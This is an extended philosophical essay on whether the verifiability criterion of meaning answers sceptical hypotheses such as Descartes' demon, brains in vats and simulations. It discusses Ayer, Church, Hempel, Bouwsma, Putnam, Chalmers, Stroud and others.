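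Carnap agrees with Schlick that "Rivers flow uphill" is meaningful but rejects his reason, which is that the fact the sentence describes is logically possible. For Carnap, the sentence is meaningful because checking it is physically possible, since anyone can take surveying instruments to a river. His criterion is stricter than Schlick's and may exclude a demon who confesses only to the dead. But like Schlick's, it does not exclude the modern form of the demon hypothesis, the brain in a vat, because no known law prevents a technician from looking into the vat.

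Schlick objects to physical possibility as the standard because we learn the laws of nature from experience and can never be certain of them. Whether a sentence had meaning would then be an empirical question, and the answer would be uncertain and a matter of degree. The objection is stronger against a sceptic. If Anna is in a vat, the laws she learned at school may describe only the simulation. To apply Carnap's test to the demon hypothesis, she has to rely on the science that the hypothesis calls into question. Carnap might not mind, since he regards the choice between such requirements as a practical decision about what language to use, but a sceptic has no obvious reason to make the same decision.

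### Formal tests that let every sentence in

So far the criterion has relied on a rough idea of an observation counting for or against a sentence. In 1936 Ayer tried to make this idea exact. By his definition, a sentence S states a genuine matter of fact if some observation statement O follows from S together with other premises, but not from those premises alone. This definition admits many sentences that strict verification excluded. For example, "These five are all the apples" implies nothing about their colour, but together with "Most apples are red" it implies that at least three of the five are red.

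Unfortunately, the definition puts no limit on the other premises. Let S be "An undetectable demon produces all our experience" and let O be "I see something white". Then we can argue:

1. S.
2. If S, then O.
3. So O.

O does not follow from the second line alone, so S passes. The same argument works for any sentence in place of S, and one can always find a suitable O. In *Ayer's first empiricist criterion of meaning*, David Lewis (2012) quotes Isaiah Berlin, who raised the objection, as calling the criterion "a good deal too liberal".

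In the 1946 second edition of his book, Ayer restricted the other premises. He called a statement directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails a further one that they do not entail alone. A statement is indirectly verifiable if it entails a new observation statement together with premises that are all analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. A meaningful synthetic statement had to be verifiable in one of these two ways. The conditional "If S, then O" no longer qualifies as a premise when S is about the undetectable demon, because it does not entail any new observation statement when combined with other observation statements.

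Alonzo Church broke this version in a review of 1949. His proof needs three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let p be "I see something white", q "I hear a whistle" and r "I smell smoke", and let S be the undetectable demon hypothesis as before. Now consider this odd sentence, X:

(not-p and q) or (r and not-S)

In words, either I see nothing white and hear a whistle, or I smell smoke and no undetectable demon is producing all our experience.

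1. Add p to X. Since p rules out the first half, the second half must be true, and r follows. By itself p does not entail r, so X is directly verifiable.
2. Add S to X. Since S rules out the second half, the first half must be true, and q follows.
3. X alone does not entail q. If it did, smelling smoke in a world without the demon would guarantee that I hear a whistle, and it does not.
4. So S, together with a directly verifiable premise, entails an observation statement that the premise alone does not entail. S is indirectly verifiable and therefore meaningful.

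The proof extends to any sentence S. If the third step fails for some S, then r and not-S together entail q. Since r alone does not entail q, not-S is directly verifiable. This shows only that the denial of S has meaning, but a denial can hardly be true or false unless the sentence it denies is too. Ayer had required verifiable premises, but Church saw that a verifiable premise can contain the demon hypothesis.

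Someone who finds X too contrived can join the demon hypothesis to an observation with "and". "I see something white, and an undetectable demon produces all our experience" entails that I see something white, so it passes the test. *Verificationism* attributes to Carl Hempel the argument that the demon hypothesis then has a truth value too. Suppose that I do see something white. The whole sentence is meaningful, so it is true or false. If it is true, there is such a demon. If it is false, there is no such demon, because I do see something white.

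Hempel's *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950) starts from the familiar requirement that a synthetic sentence be testable by experience, at least in principle. After reviewing attempts to define such a test, Hempel decided, as Uebel reports, that only larger stretches of discourse or whole theories have empirical significance. This makes it easier for the demon hypothesis to pass. If we add to the whole of physics the claim that an undetectable demon produces all our experience in accordance with physical law, the enlarged theory makes every prediction about our experience that physics makes. If only the theory as a whole can pass or fail, it passes, and the demon hypothesis counts as meaningful because it is part of that theory.

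### Later repairs

Gemes tries to separate the parts of a theory that contribute to its observable consequences from the parts that don't. This is difficult because we can write down the same theory in different ways. One of his examples, adapted to the demon, has two axioms, "There is a demon" and "Sydney has a harbour bridge". If we delete the first axiom, we lose no observable consequences. But we could also state the theory as "There is a demon" and "If there is a demon, Sydney has a harbour bridge". This version has exactly the same consequences, yet if we delete its first axiom, we can no longer derive that Sydney has a harbour bridge.

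Gemes answers that not every consequence of a theory is part of its content. A consequence is excluded if the theory also entails something stronger that uses only the elementary sentences in that consequence. "If there is a demon, Sydney has a harbour bridge" is therefore not part of the content, because the theory entails the stronger "Sydney has a harbour bridge". A natural way of writing the theory lists only parts of its content and does not repeat any of them. Only the first version does this, and in it the demon is idle. The same procedure shows what is wrong with adding a demon to physics.

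It is less clear that this helps against a sceptic, whose demon *replaces* the physical world. Suppose a theory has two axioms, "There is a cup here" and "If there is a cup here, it looks as if there is". If only statements about how things look count as observational, Gemes's rule turns the second axiom into "It looks as if there is a cup here". The first axiom then adds no observational consequences, just as the demon added none. A scientist can avoid this result by counting cups as observable, but the positivist relied on statements about how things look to find the demon untestable.

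Gemes also separates empirical significance from meaning. He mentions an example of Herbert Feigl's, the final version of Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The theory included hypotheses whose effects cancelled out, so that no experiment could reveal the ether, and Einstein dismissed it because it could not be tested. A physicist can drop the ether for this reason without holding that "There is an ether" is neither true nor false. If the only objection to the demon is that he makes no difference to our predictions, he might still exist, and the sceptic never said that he made such a difference.

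Uebel thinks philosophers gave up on a formal criterion too early. He points to James Justus, who in 2014 revived Carnap's last criterion for theoretical *terms*, and to Sebastian Lutz, who in 2017 derived a criterion for theoretical *sentences* from Carnap's later work. A criterion for terms does not obviously rule out any of the demon hypotheses. "Demon" and "deceive" have a use in the story of the confessing demon, and if any grammatical combination of approved terms has meaning, the story of the undetectable demon has meaning too.

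Earlier, Lutz (2012), in *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, had found that many of the proposed criteria are equivalent or closely related. For example, one of David Lewis's criteria matches one by the Polish logician Marian Przełęcki. This is some evidence that the positivists were after a definite concept. But Lutz designs his definitions to serve a chosen purpose, not to capture anyone's intuitions. A criterion made this way can be useful to science without giving the sceptic any reason to think that his hypothesis lacks a truth value. Other philosophers, among them Hannes Leitgeb, have framed the criterion in terms of probability instead of deduction.

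### Counting simplicity as evidence

*Verificationism Revisited* does without a formal definition. It holds that a statement is meaningful if and only if it is logically possible to have evidence for or against it, and it counts simplicity, economy and explanatory power as evidence along with observation. Suppose someone says the universe shrank overnight, together with our bodies and all our rulers. No measurement this morning could show whether it did. The essay still counts the view that the universe did not shrink as reasonably well confirmed, because it is simpler.

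The undetectable demon is in much the same position as the shrinking universe. If the ordinary hypothesis is simpler or explains more, that is evidence against the demon, so his story is meaningful and we have a reason to think it false. If the demon were the simpler explanation, that would be evidence for him. All four demon hypotheses then pass the test. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity counts against a demon, since he would be a single cause for everything. But a verificationist who counts simplicity and explanatory power as evidence can no longer call the sceptic's hypothesis meaningless, and has to argue that it is less likely to be true.

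## If nothing could tell the two worlds apart, are they the same world?

The verifiability criterion is all one needs to call the demon hypothesis meaningless. The stronger verification theory of meaning supports a different reply. If every observation that would verify the ordinary hypothesis would also verify a matched demon hypothesis, then the two have the same meaning, and the demon hypothesis is an odd way of stating what we already believe.

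### From the same test to the same meaning

Suppose Anna says that there is a teapot in the cupboard. Her friend Ben, who has been reading Descartes, says that a demon is giving her experience as if there were a teapot in the cupboard. She opens the door and seems to see a teapot. This supports both remarks, since Ben's demon would show her exactly that. If she seemed to see a bare shelf, both of them would have to take their remarks back. With a matched demon, the same holds for every observation anyone could make. The argument then runs:

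1. The meaning of a synthetic sentence is its method of verification.
2. Any observation counts for or against the matched demon hypothesis exactly as much as it counts for or against the ordinary hypothesis.
3. So the two hypotheses have the same method of verification.
4. So they have the same meaning.
5. Sentences with the same meaning are true or false together.
6. So if the ordinary hypothesis is true, the matched demon hypothesis is true as well.

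Reichenbach held a version of this principle for probabilities, on which hypotheses that agree about the probability of every observation have the same meaning.

If the argument is sound, both forms of the sceptical argument fail. The closure argument assumes that having hands excludes the demon hypothesis, so anyone who knows that they have hands must also know that there is no demon. But if the two hypotheses are the same, neither can exclude the other. The underdetermination argument requires two rival hypotheses that the evidence fails to decide between, and here there would be only one. Evidence also fails to favour "The shop is north of the church" over "The church is south of the shop", but this is no reason for doubt, because the two sentences mean the same thing.

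A positivist cannot consistently give this reply and also call the demon hypothesis meaningless. Anna's remark about the teapot is meaningful, so if Ben's remark means the same thing, it is meaningful too, and it may well be true.

One school could easily arrive at both. Nothing would count in favour of a demon *rather than* ordinary causes, so the hypothesis looks empty. But all the usual evidence would count in favour of Ben's whole story, which includes everything the demon shows us. A careful verificationist could say that Ben's story has the ordinary meaning and that only his claim to be describing something different is empty. This is much like what Schlick said about the electron's undetectable nucleus. The verificationist would then have to stop calling the whole story nonsense.

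Descartes' demon has also arranged things so that there is no earth or sky, and Ben might likewise add "and there is no teapot". On the verification theory, "There is a teapot" means only that certain experiences would occur under certain conditions. Ben has already granted that they all would, so his addition contradicts the rest of his story. If he leaves it out and describes only the demon's activities, his story is true on the sameness reading. Either way it is not a sceptical hypothesis, because it cannot be true while most of our beliefs are false.

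### Bouwsma's paper world

O. K. Bouwsma, an American philosopher close to Wittgenstein, reached a similar conclusion by telling a story. His essay *Descartes' Evil Genius* (1949), which the blog post *Bouwsma* (2019) quotes at length, is about a young man called Tom, his girlfriend Milly, and a demon who wants to deceive him. The demon first makes a world entirely out of paper, but Tom discovers the trick because he can tell paper from real things. This is an ordinary illusion, in which Tom mistakes one thing for another and further experience corrects him.

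The demon then tries for a perfect illusion. He destroys everything, including the paper, but arranges for Tom to go on seeing, hearing and smelling just as before. Tom will now think he sees flowers and Milly when nothing is there. The trick works so well that Tom notices no change, and the demon gets no satisfaction from it. So he enters Tom's mind and whispers "Flowers?" when Tom is admiring the vase on the table. Tom looks again and sees that of course they are flowers.

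In the end the demon has to explain his deception, so he puts the flowers in front of a mirror. He says that the flowers in the mirror are a "thin" illusion, which one can see but not touch or smell, and that the flowers on the table are a "thick" one. He knows this because he has a sense that humans lack, which Bouwsma calls "cerpicio". When he uses it on the flowers, he finds nothing there. Tom replies that, because of this extra sense, the demon does not mean by "illusion" or "flowers" what people mean by them, and that the things people call "flowers" are still on the table. He adds that a demon who intends to deceive "must learn the language of those you are to deceive".

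So the perfect illusion deceives nobody. To be deceived, Tom would have to believe something false, but what he believes when he says "There are flowers" is true. He never believed that a sense he had not heard of would detect the flowers.

Bouwsma gets this result from how people use the words "illusion" and "flowers", without stating a theory of meaning. People do learn the word "illusion" from cases that somebody detected, such as mirror images and paper flowers, but it does not follow that the victim of an illusion could always detect it. A false entry in a ledger is still false after someone forges receipts to match it. To rule out a perfect illusion, Bouwsma must also claim that "flowers" means no more than what people can find with their own senses, which comes close to the verification theory.

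### The demon knows the difference

An obvious objection is that the demon can tell the two worlds apart. His extra sense detected the flowers before he destroyed them, and now it does not. If his observations count, the two hypotheses have different methods of verification, and step 2 of the argument fails.

Tom answers that he and the demon speak different languages. This makes meaning depend on what the speaker can observe, as Ayer's version of the criterion did, and again implies that two people who seem to be discussing the same thing are not. Yet Tom understands the demon rather well. He works out that the demon destroyed what it used to "cerpicio", and that none of it is left. Similarly, a woman blind from birth can understand that ripe tomatoes differ from unripe ones in a way that other people can see, and she can be wrong about a tomato's colour. Tom seems to have learned a fact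 about his surroundings that he could not have learned through his senses, and the only question is whether that fact makes "There are flowers" false.

Bouwsma's story raises a further difficulty, because Tom lived among real flowers and knew the real Milly before the demon started work. If he says "This is the girl I met last summer", he is wrong, because the demon destroyed her. Bouwsma's conclusion would be much more plausible if Tom had lived among thick illusions all his life.

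### Putnam on what words refer to

Past connections of this kind are central to Hilary Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). As Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, remarks, people usually suppose that the vat is just a new example in place of Descartes' demon. Putnam changed more than the example. He holds that a word refers to a thing only if the two have the right sort of causal connection. If an ant crawling across the sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, it has not drawn Churchill. Putnam then imagines that all sentient beings are brains in vats, connected to a computer that nobody programmed. He leaves out the scientist because a brain could pick up the word "vat" from a scientist who talked to it. The argument is roughly this:

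1. Suppose that we are, and always have been, brains in such vats.
2. Then our words "brain" and "vat" have no suitable causal connection with real brains and vats, and do not refer to them.
3. So our sentence "We are brains in a vat" does not state that we are brains in a vat. It states something about the world as it appears to us, in which we have bodies and walk about, and it is false.
4. So if we are brains in a vat, our sentence "We are brains in a vat" is false.

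The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the third step depends on what the words of a brain in a vat refer to. If they refer to sense-impressions, the sentence is false, because the brain has no impression of being in a vat. Donald Davidson thought they would refer to the electronic states of the computer, in which case the sentence might be true. Wright's reconstruction avoids the question. In my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in a vat, but in the language of a lifelong brain in a vat it does not. So I do not speak that language, and I am not such a brain.

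The brain can go through the reasoning of this shorter version in its own words, so critics say that I may use the opening claim only if I already know which of the two languages I speak. More generally, many of them think that a causal theory of reference would prevent us from knowing what our own words mean, though Ludwig (1992) argues in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that it would not. Thomas Nagel raised a different objection. If the argument works, he has to express his scepticism by saying that perhaps he lacks the concepts to think the truth about what he is, instead of saying that perhaps he is a brain in a vat. That seems to him just as sceptical.

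Putnam does not need verificationism for any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* traces his argument to semantic externalism, the view that what our sentences mean depends partly on our surroundings. His second step conflicts with the verification theory. A lifelong brain in a vat and a woman with a body could have exactly the same experiences, and would then verify "There is a tree" in the same way. The verification theory implies that they mean the same by it, whereas Putnam says that they do not. The two approaches look alike because both reject the idea that all our beliefs could be false however good our evidence was. But they disagree about the lifelong vat, since the verificationist takes "We are brains in a vat" to be an odd way of stating the truth, while Putnam thinks it is false whenever we say it.

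They also differ over a brain that surgeons put in a vat only yesterday. Wright argues that Putnam's argument does not apply to this case. If surgeons removed Anna's brain last night and connected it to a computer, her words "brain", "vat" and "kitchen" still refer to real brains, vats and kitchens, because she learned the words from them. When she says this morning that she is in her kitchen, she is wrong. If she wonders whether she is a brain in a vat, the answer is yes.

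Suppose that the surgeons never release Anna and the computer never makes a mistake. From last night on, she has exactly the experiences she would have had at home. If only her own future observations count, "Surgeons took my brain out last night" means the same as "I slept until seven", which is very hard to accept. If the surgeons' observations count, the sentences differ in meaning and the sceptic has a hypothesis that Anna cannot rule out. The verificationist faced the same choice with the hidden demon, but saying that the two hypotheses mean the same is even less attractive here.

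### Chalmers on simulated worlds

David Chalmers thinks that the beliefs of a lifelong brain in a vat are mostly true, but he does not think that its world is the same as an ordinary one. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, written for the website of the film *The Matrix*, considers the hypothesis that he has always received his experience from a computer simulation of a world. He argues that anyone who accepts this should accept a package of three claims, and the other way round:

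1. Physical processes consist of computations at a level below that of particles.
2. Our minds lie outside physical space and time but interact with what is in it.
3. Beings outside physical space and time created it.

Each claim might be false, but none, if true, would show that there are no tables. If physicists found that particles consist of bits, they would have learned what tables are made of. Most people who believe that God created the world do not doubt that it contains chairs. Descartes himself believed both that the mind is not physical and that he had a body. Chalmers concludes that the simulation hypothesis, like quantum mechanics, is a theory of what the world is ultimately like, and that it does not undermine our everyday beliefs.

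A natural objection is that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers replies that he need not claim every simulation is real. A computation detailed enough to simulate all of physics has something that corresponds to each particle and behaves as it does, so it could turn out to be what underlies real physics. If a computation does underlie our physics, it makes no difference what runs it or why someone built it. The computation must also cause our experiences in the right way, so one running in a laboratory with nobody connected to it would be only a simulation.

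If a brain thinks it is in Tucson when its vat is in New York, Chalmers says, its word "Tucson" refers to a place in the simulation, and it may well be in that place. This resembles Putnam's view, but Chalmers does not start from a theory of reference. He thinks the causal theory alone proves little, because some words, such as "phlogiston" (the old name for a substance that was supposed to escape from burning things), refer to nothing despite their many causal connections. He also thinks a sceptic can get round Putnam by using more general words. "Brain" may refer only to brains of the kind we have met, but "something that gets its experience from a computer simulation" picks out the same sort of thing whoever says it, so lifelong victims of a simulation can use it to describe their situation truly.

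Chalmers differs from the verificationist mainly in holding that two worlds could be indistinguishable to everyone in them and still differ in what lies underneath. He rejects the view that appearance is reality. He also allows that there would be no tables if his *chaos hypothesis* were true, on which our experiences are just as they are but have no causes and are orderly by an enormous coincidence. Someone who took "There is a table" to be about the course of our actual experience would have to say that there are tables even then.

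How many of Anna's beliefs are true depends on the sceptical scenario. If Descartes' demon works out a whole world in his head to decide what to show her, Chalmers says that this world exists and consists of processes in the demon's mind. If the demon works out only the room she is in, only that room exists, and her beliefs about Peru are false. If her brain was put in a vat yesterday, Chalmers agrees with Wright that her beliefs about her new surroundings are false, but adds that most of her older beliefs are still true, including those about her birthplace and the water in the oceans.

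Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, summarises what his book *Reality+* (2022) says about the hypothesis in three theses: the things around us are real if we are in a simulation, we cannot know that we are not in one, and we could live a good life there. Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke reject the first thesis, and Peacocke also thinks we can know that we are not in a simulation. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, leaves aside how many of our beliefs would be true in a simulation and argues that we should not take the possibility seriously.

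### Tables, but what kind?

Chalmers accepts that we cannot know that we are not in a simulation, and Avnur (2023), in *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, argues that this leaves the sceptical problem unsolved. Suppose tables exist whether wood, a computer or a demon causes them. Someone who used to say "I do not know whether there is a table here" must now say "I do not know whether this table is a demon's idea". Avnur thinks anyone worried by the first admission should be just as worried by the second, since the possibilities they cannot rule out are the same.

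Avnur imagines a sceptic who grants that something causes her table experiences and calls that cause, whatever it is, a "tabby". She then knows that there are tabbies, and knows as much about the world as Chalmers does when he says that there are tables. Avnur compares this to the problem of other minds. If a philosopher persuaded us that there are other minds by arguing that minds need not be conscious, we would still not know whether anyone else is conscious, which is what we wanted to know.

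Chalmers can reply that not knowing what tables are ultimately made of is ordinary humility, like not knowing what lies beneath the smallest known particles. Avnur answers that physicists can hope to find out more, whereas a demon could plant all their evidence, so Anna could never learn what lies behind her experience. Chalmers may also be unable to separate the two kinds of ignorance. Gaultier (2023) suggests that if a vat-dweller's everyday beliefs are true for the reasons Chalmers gives, then so are its beliefs about the ultimate nature of things. The vat-dweller might then have true beliefs about that nature and still be ignorant of it.

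Avnur's objection does not work against the verificationist, who denies that any ignorance remains. If no possible observation could distinguish a demon's table from a wooden one, then on his view there is no further fact about which of them Anna has. The sameness reading therefore answers the sceptic more completely than Chalmers does, but to accept it we have to believe more.

### The cost

If "There is a table next door" means the same in a demon's world as in an ordinary one, its meaning can include only what the two worlds are sure to share, which is experience. The sentence then means something like "Anyone who went next door would have experiences as of a table". This view, that statements about physical things are statements about actual and possible experience, is called *phenomenalism*.

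A phenomenalist cannot give the usual explanation of why Anna would see a table if she went next door, which is that there is a table there. On his view, the table's being there just is the fact that she would see it, so he has to accept such facts without further explanation. The translation is also hard to finish. "If Anna went next door" mentions a door and Anna's body, so it too needs translating into statements about experience, as do any physical conditions that the new statements mention. Ben could fairly say that Anna has kept her teapot by changing what she meant by it. Schlick would deny that anything has changed, because he thought that people never meant more than this by saying that a castle exists.

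Other people are a harder case than teapots. In Fogelman's example, a demon has invented Anna's sister. Anna's evidence for "My sister is fond of me" is the same as it would be in an ordinary world, so the argument from the same test to the same meaning implies that the sentence is still true. Carnap and Schlick accepted something close to this when they explained other people's feelings in terms of behaviour. But most people would say that Anna is badly deceived. If the verificationist agrees, he has to admit that two worlds can differ although nothing in Anna's experience could reveal it, and then he has no clear reason to deny the same about tables.

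Chalmers does not have to choose, because he never claimed that every belief survives. He thinks that "friend", unlike "Tucson", keeps its meaning inside a simulation, so Anna has friends only if there are conscious beings behind the people she meets, as there are in a simulation with many vats. He adds that we can doubt other minds without supposing that we are in a simulation, but this does not help someone alone with a demon. Avnur notes that Barry Stroud counts our ignorance of other people as part of what is disturbing about scepticism.

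Scepticism also threatens beliefs about the past. Bertrand Russell described a world that began only recently, complete with fossils and people who seem to remember earlier years. Chalmers considers the corresponding simulation and concludes that its inhabitants are right about the tables in front of them and wrong about their childhoods. The verificationist again has to decide which observations count. If only present and future ones do, "The world began five minutes ago" means the same as "The world is very old", because no future discovery would favour one over the other. If he also counts what people could have observed last century, the two sentences differ in meaning, and Anna faces a meaningful sceptical hypothesis about the past with only her memories and records to go on.

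## The sceptic's reply: ordinary statements are the ones at risk

The verificationist's replies to the demon all assume that experience bears on "There is a teapot in the cupboard" but not on the claim that an undetectable demon is responsible for our experiences. A sceptic will reject the first half of this assumption. He thinks that nothing we could see or touch would give us a reason to believe in the teapot, and if he is right, the verifiability criterion makes the statement about the teapot meaningless too.

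### Stroud's objection

This objection comes from Barry Stroud, who thinks the only answer to the philosophers' question about our knowledge of the external world is that we can know nothing about it. *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (Stroud 1984) explains how Descartes could judge all his sensory beliefs by a single example. Since mistakes about distant towers do not discredit the senses in general, Descartes picks the most favourable case, a man sitting by the fire with a piece of paper in his hand. If that man does not know what is in front of him, nobody knows anything about the world through the senses. The sceptic can argue in the same way about verification, since if looking at a tree in daylight does not count in favour of there being a tree, nothing does.

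This leaves the verificationist with three claims that cannot all be true:

1. "There is a tree in front of me" has cognitive meaning.
2. A synthetic sentence has cognitive meaning only if experience could count for or against it.
3. No experience could count for or against "There is a tree in front of me".

The sentence about the tree is as clear an example of a meaningful sentence as we have. If the verificationist accepts the sceptic's claim about experience, he must either call that sentence meaningless or give up the criterion. To avoid that choice, he has to show that experience can support the sentence. But showing that would answer the sceptic without any help from the criterion. *Verificationism Revisited* uses this example to present the dilemma, calls the appeal to the criterion "otiose", and credits the point to Stroud.

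*Stroud's Carnap* objects that Carnap was defending his own talk of abstract entities, not using the criterion to refute Descartes' sceptic. Even if that is right about Carnap, anyone who uses the criterion against the sceptic still faces the dilemma.

The verificationist could answer the sceptic if he had reasons for the criterion that did not depend on examining sentences like the one about the tree. Suppose someone tells you that the Red Lion has no fire exit. If you know that every pub in town has one only because you have visited them all, your visit to the Red Lion already shows that the claim is false, and the generalisation adds nothing. But if you know that the council never licenses a pub without a fire exit, you can use that rule to show this. The verificationist needs something like the council's rule, a theory of why a sentence could not have meaning unless experience could bear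 on it.

*Verificationism Revisited* argues that nobody is likely to find one, because such theories are contentious and people will not believe them until they give the right results for sentences about trees. Hannes Leitgeb has since tried in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion* (2024), where he derives a revised criterion from premises about probabilistic confirmation and about meaning, which he treats as the change a sentence makes to the context of a conversation. If those premises are plausible in their own right, his criterion is not idle in the way Stroud described. The sceptic can still accept the criterion and argue from it in the opposite direction.

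### Running the argument backwards

Stroud had discussed verification in a 1968 paper on transcendental arguments, which start from the fact that we think or speak in a certain way and conclude that the world must be as such thinking requires. Greenberg's Cambridge lecture notes, *Are transcendental arguments committed to verificationism?*, set out the example from P. F. Strawson that Stroud criticised. We take some of the things we see now to be the same things we saw earlier. Strawson argues that we could do this only if we had criteria for recognising a thing as the same one and things often met those criteria. He concludes that some objects continue to exist while nobody perceives them.

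The conclusion does not follow, because a thing can satisfy our criteria without being what we take it to be. Greenberg gives the example of witches in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when many women satisfied the criteria for being a witch though none was one. Strawson therefore needs a further premise, that if things satisfy our best criteria, we know that objects continue to exist unperceived. Stroud calls this a verification principle and points out that it makes the rest of the argument unnecessary, because it implies by itself that "If the skeptic's claim makes sense it must be false".

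Greenberg gives two reasons why this does not dispose of the sceptic. A sentence can pass the test because experience could count *against* it, so knowing that "Objects exist unperceived" is meaningful does not tell us that it is true. The sceptic can also argue as follows:

1. Experience can never count for or against "Objects exist unperceived".
2. If experience can never count for or against a sentence, the sentence is meaningless.
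3. So "Objects exist unperceived" is meaningless.

Someone who started out believing that his bicycle stays in the shed while he is at work will not feel that this has rescued his belief. *Transcendental Arguments* (2005) finds the same pattern in Kant. It holds that his early relative of the verifiability criterion supports scepticism, although it considers Stroud's objection to transcendental arguments harmless.

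McGinn, in *Inverted Positivism*, imagines a philosopher who accepts the sceptic's version. Otto Otto, a member of the Vienna Oval, holds that every meaningful statement must be verifiable. He also agrees with the sceptic that we cannot justify any statement about the external world, since we could be brains in vats. He concludes that logic and mathematics are meaningful, because nobody can cast doubt on statements like "Bachelors are unmarried males", but that physics and everyday statements about furniture are not. When people protest, Otto allows science a lower kind of meaning, as grammatical and useful talk, much as the real positivists did for ethics. Otto is a parody, but it is hard to say where he goes wrong without explaining how experience supports statements about furniture, which is what the sceptic asked for.

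### Confirmation without knowledge

One could answer that Otto asks for conclusive verification, which most of the Vienna Circle had stopped demanding. Blanshard's version of the objection, in *Linguistic Philosophy*, depends on that demand and concludes that the positivists ought to regard any remark about an apple as metaphysics. A verificationist who asks only for confirmation can reply that one bite is good evidence for such a remark.

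The same reply has some force against the sceptic. Suppose Anna thinks a matched demon hypothesis, on which there are no trees, is exactly as probable as the ordinary hypothesis. She is about to look out of the window of a house she has never visited before, and she thinks that on either hypothesis there is a one in ten chance that she will seem to see a tree. Ordinary mistakes aside, the probability that there *is* a tree outside is one in twenty, because this requires both that the ordinary hypothesis is true and that she will seem to see a tree. She looks, and seems to see one. The demon hypothesis is as probable as before, but the probability that there is a tree has risen from one in twenty to one in two.

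So experience has counted in favour of "There is a tree outside", even on assumptions generous to the sceptic. Anna still does not know that there is a tree, since an even chance is not enough for knowledge. A sceptic who claims only that we have no *knowledge* of the world can agree that sentences about trees are confirmable, and the verificationist can defend their meaningfulness without refuting him. This greatly weakens Stroud's dilemma as an objection to the criterion, though the criterion still does not answer scepticism.

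Wright (2018) observes in *Facts and Certainty* that the best sceptical paradoxes, if they succeed, rule out reasonable belief as well as knowledge, so that any opinion is as good as any other. A sceptic who goes this far will ask what entitles Anna to give the ordinary hypothesis a probability of one half, or any probability at all. If nothing does, she cannot say that looking out of the window made a tree more probable, and she faces the original dilemma again.

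### Denying the demon

Suppose the verificationist has dealt with the tree and now applies the criterion to the undetectable demon. If "A demon is deceiving me" is neither true nor false, the same holds for "No demon is deceiving me". He therefore cannot reassure anyone that there is no demon, or even that a demon is unlikely. He also cannot agree with someone who is surer of having hands than of anything in the sceptic's argument, and so infers that no demon is deceiving him.

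Both premises of the closure argument are about knowing that no demon is deceiving me. One could hold that a sentence with a meaningless part is itself meaningless, so neither premise is true. Or one could hold that "I know that no demon is deceiving me" is false, because nobody can know what is not true. It is then true that I do not know it, but there is no longer any reason to think that knowing I have hands requires me to know it. The closure principle concerns what people can deduce from what they know, and a meaningless sentence cannot be deduced from anything. The argument fails on both views.

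The verifiability criterion rules out only some sceptical hypotheses. HKU's *Topics in Analytic Philosophy* (2006), a handout on Stroud, states his argument with a dream instead of the demon. To know anything about the world outside my mind, I would have to know that I am awake, and I can never know this. "I am dreaming" is meaningful by the positivists' standards because I might wake up, so the criterion does not rule out this version.

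Even with the undetectable demon, it is hard to maintain that there is nothing to deduce. Consider "I have no hands, though every experience anyone has will be as if I had them". It does not mention a demon, and the verificationist accepts each half as meaningful. If he calls the whole meaningless, he has to explain how joining two meaningful sentences with "though" produces nonsense. If he calls it meaningful, he has admitted a matched sceptical hypothesis, and anyone who knows that he has hands can deduce that it is false. Schlick would probably have called it a contradiction, but that reply depends on the verification theory of meaning and leads back to phenomenalism.

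The underdetermination argument also fails if the demon hypothesis is meaningless, because it needs that hypothesis as a rival to our ordinary beliefs. But removing an argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If the only witness who placed a man at the scene of a burglary withdraws her statement, the jury loses a reason to think he was there but still doesn't know where he was. Similarly, declaring the demon hypothesis meaningless gives me no evidence that I have hands.

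*Verificationism Revisited*, which discusses comparisons of how well off different people are, calls this sort of victory Pyrrhic. If nobody could have any evidence about whether Ravi enjoyed a concert more than Sue did, the sceptic counts this among the things we cannot know. The verificationist removes it from the list as meaningless, but nobody knows any more than before. The sceptic thinks that we know much less than we suppose, and he can happily accept that there is also less to know.

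That is a little hard on the verificationist. If seven of the ten questions on an exam turn out to be misprints without answers, a student who answered the other three has learned nothing, but she is no longer ignorant of anything on the paper. Likewise, if questions about the demon are meaningless, we are not ignorant of their answers. But "Is there a tree in front of me?" is still a meaningful question, and the sceptic says that we cannot answer that one either.

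### Scepticism without a demon

The sceptic can also leave the demon out from the start. Grayling argues in *Scepticism* that scepticism is really a reasoned challenge rather than doubt or denial. On his account, the sceptic challenges people who claim knowledge in some area to defend their grounds. Such a challenge can concern ordinary sentences.

The most general challenge comes from Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic. Anna believes that her train leaves at ten past nine because she read it in the timetable. She trusts the timetable because it was right last week, and she believes it was right because she remembers catching the train. If she keeps giving new reasons, she never finishes. If she comes back to the timetable, she is arguing in a circle. If she stops, she has given no reason for her last claim. Sextus concludes that nobody can justify any statement.

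The criterion does bear on this argument. If it were logically impossible to justify belief in any statement to any degree, no statement would meet the criterion, so none would have meaning. Some statements obviously do have meaning, so, as *Verificationism Revisited* points out, a verificationist must reject Sextus's conclusion. Otto's trick is harder to use here, because a sceptic who decided that every sentence was meaningless would have to include his own. But the sceptic can say that he is only drawing out the consequences of his opponents' beliefs. The verificationist also has not learned which way of ending the chain of reasons is acceptable, so he knows that Sextus went wrong but not where.

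Induction, or reasoning from past cases to new ones, is a worse problem for the verificationist. We expect a kettle to heat water tomorrow because it has done so before. David Hume asked what reason the past gives us for such expectations, since any argument that the future will resemble the past seems to assume that it will. "The kettle will heat water tomorrow" and "The kettle will freeze water tomorrow" both meet the verifiability criterion, because we can wait and see. The criterion therefore counts both sentences as meaningful, but we can't use it to decide which one the evidence supports today.

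Okasha (2001), in *Verificationism, realism and scepticism*, bases a general argument on this difference. No data that anyone could possibly collect would decide between the rivals in the case of a matched demon, whereas in the case of the kettle only the data we actually have fail to decide. Okasha argues that verificationism cannot solve problems about actual data, which he thinks are just as pressing, and that the wish to avoid scepticism is therefore not reason enough to become a verificationist. The confessing demon is like the kettle, because a confession would be evidence for the demon, but Anna has not heard one and has to decide tonight what to believe.

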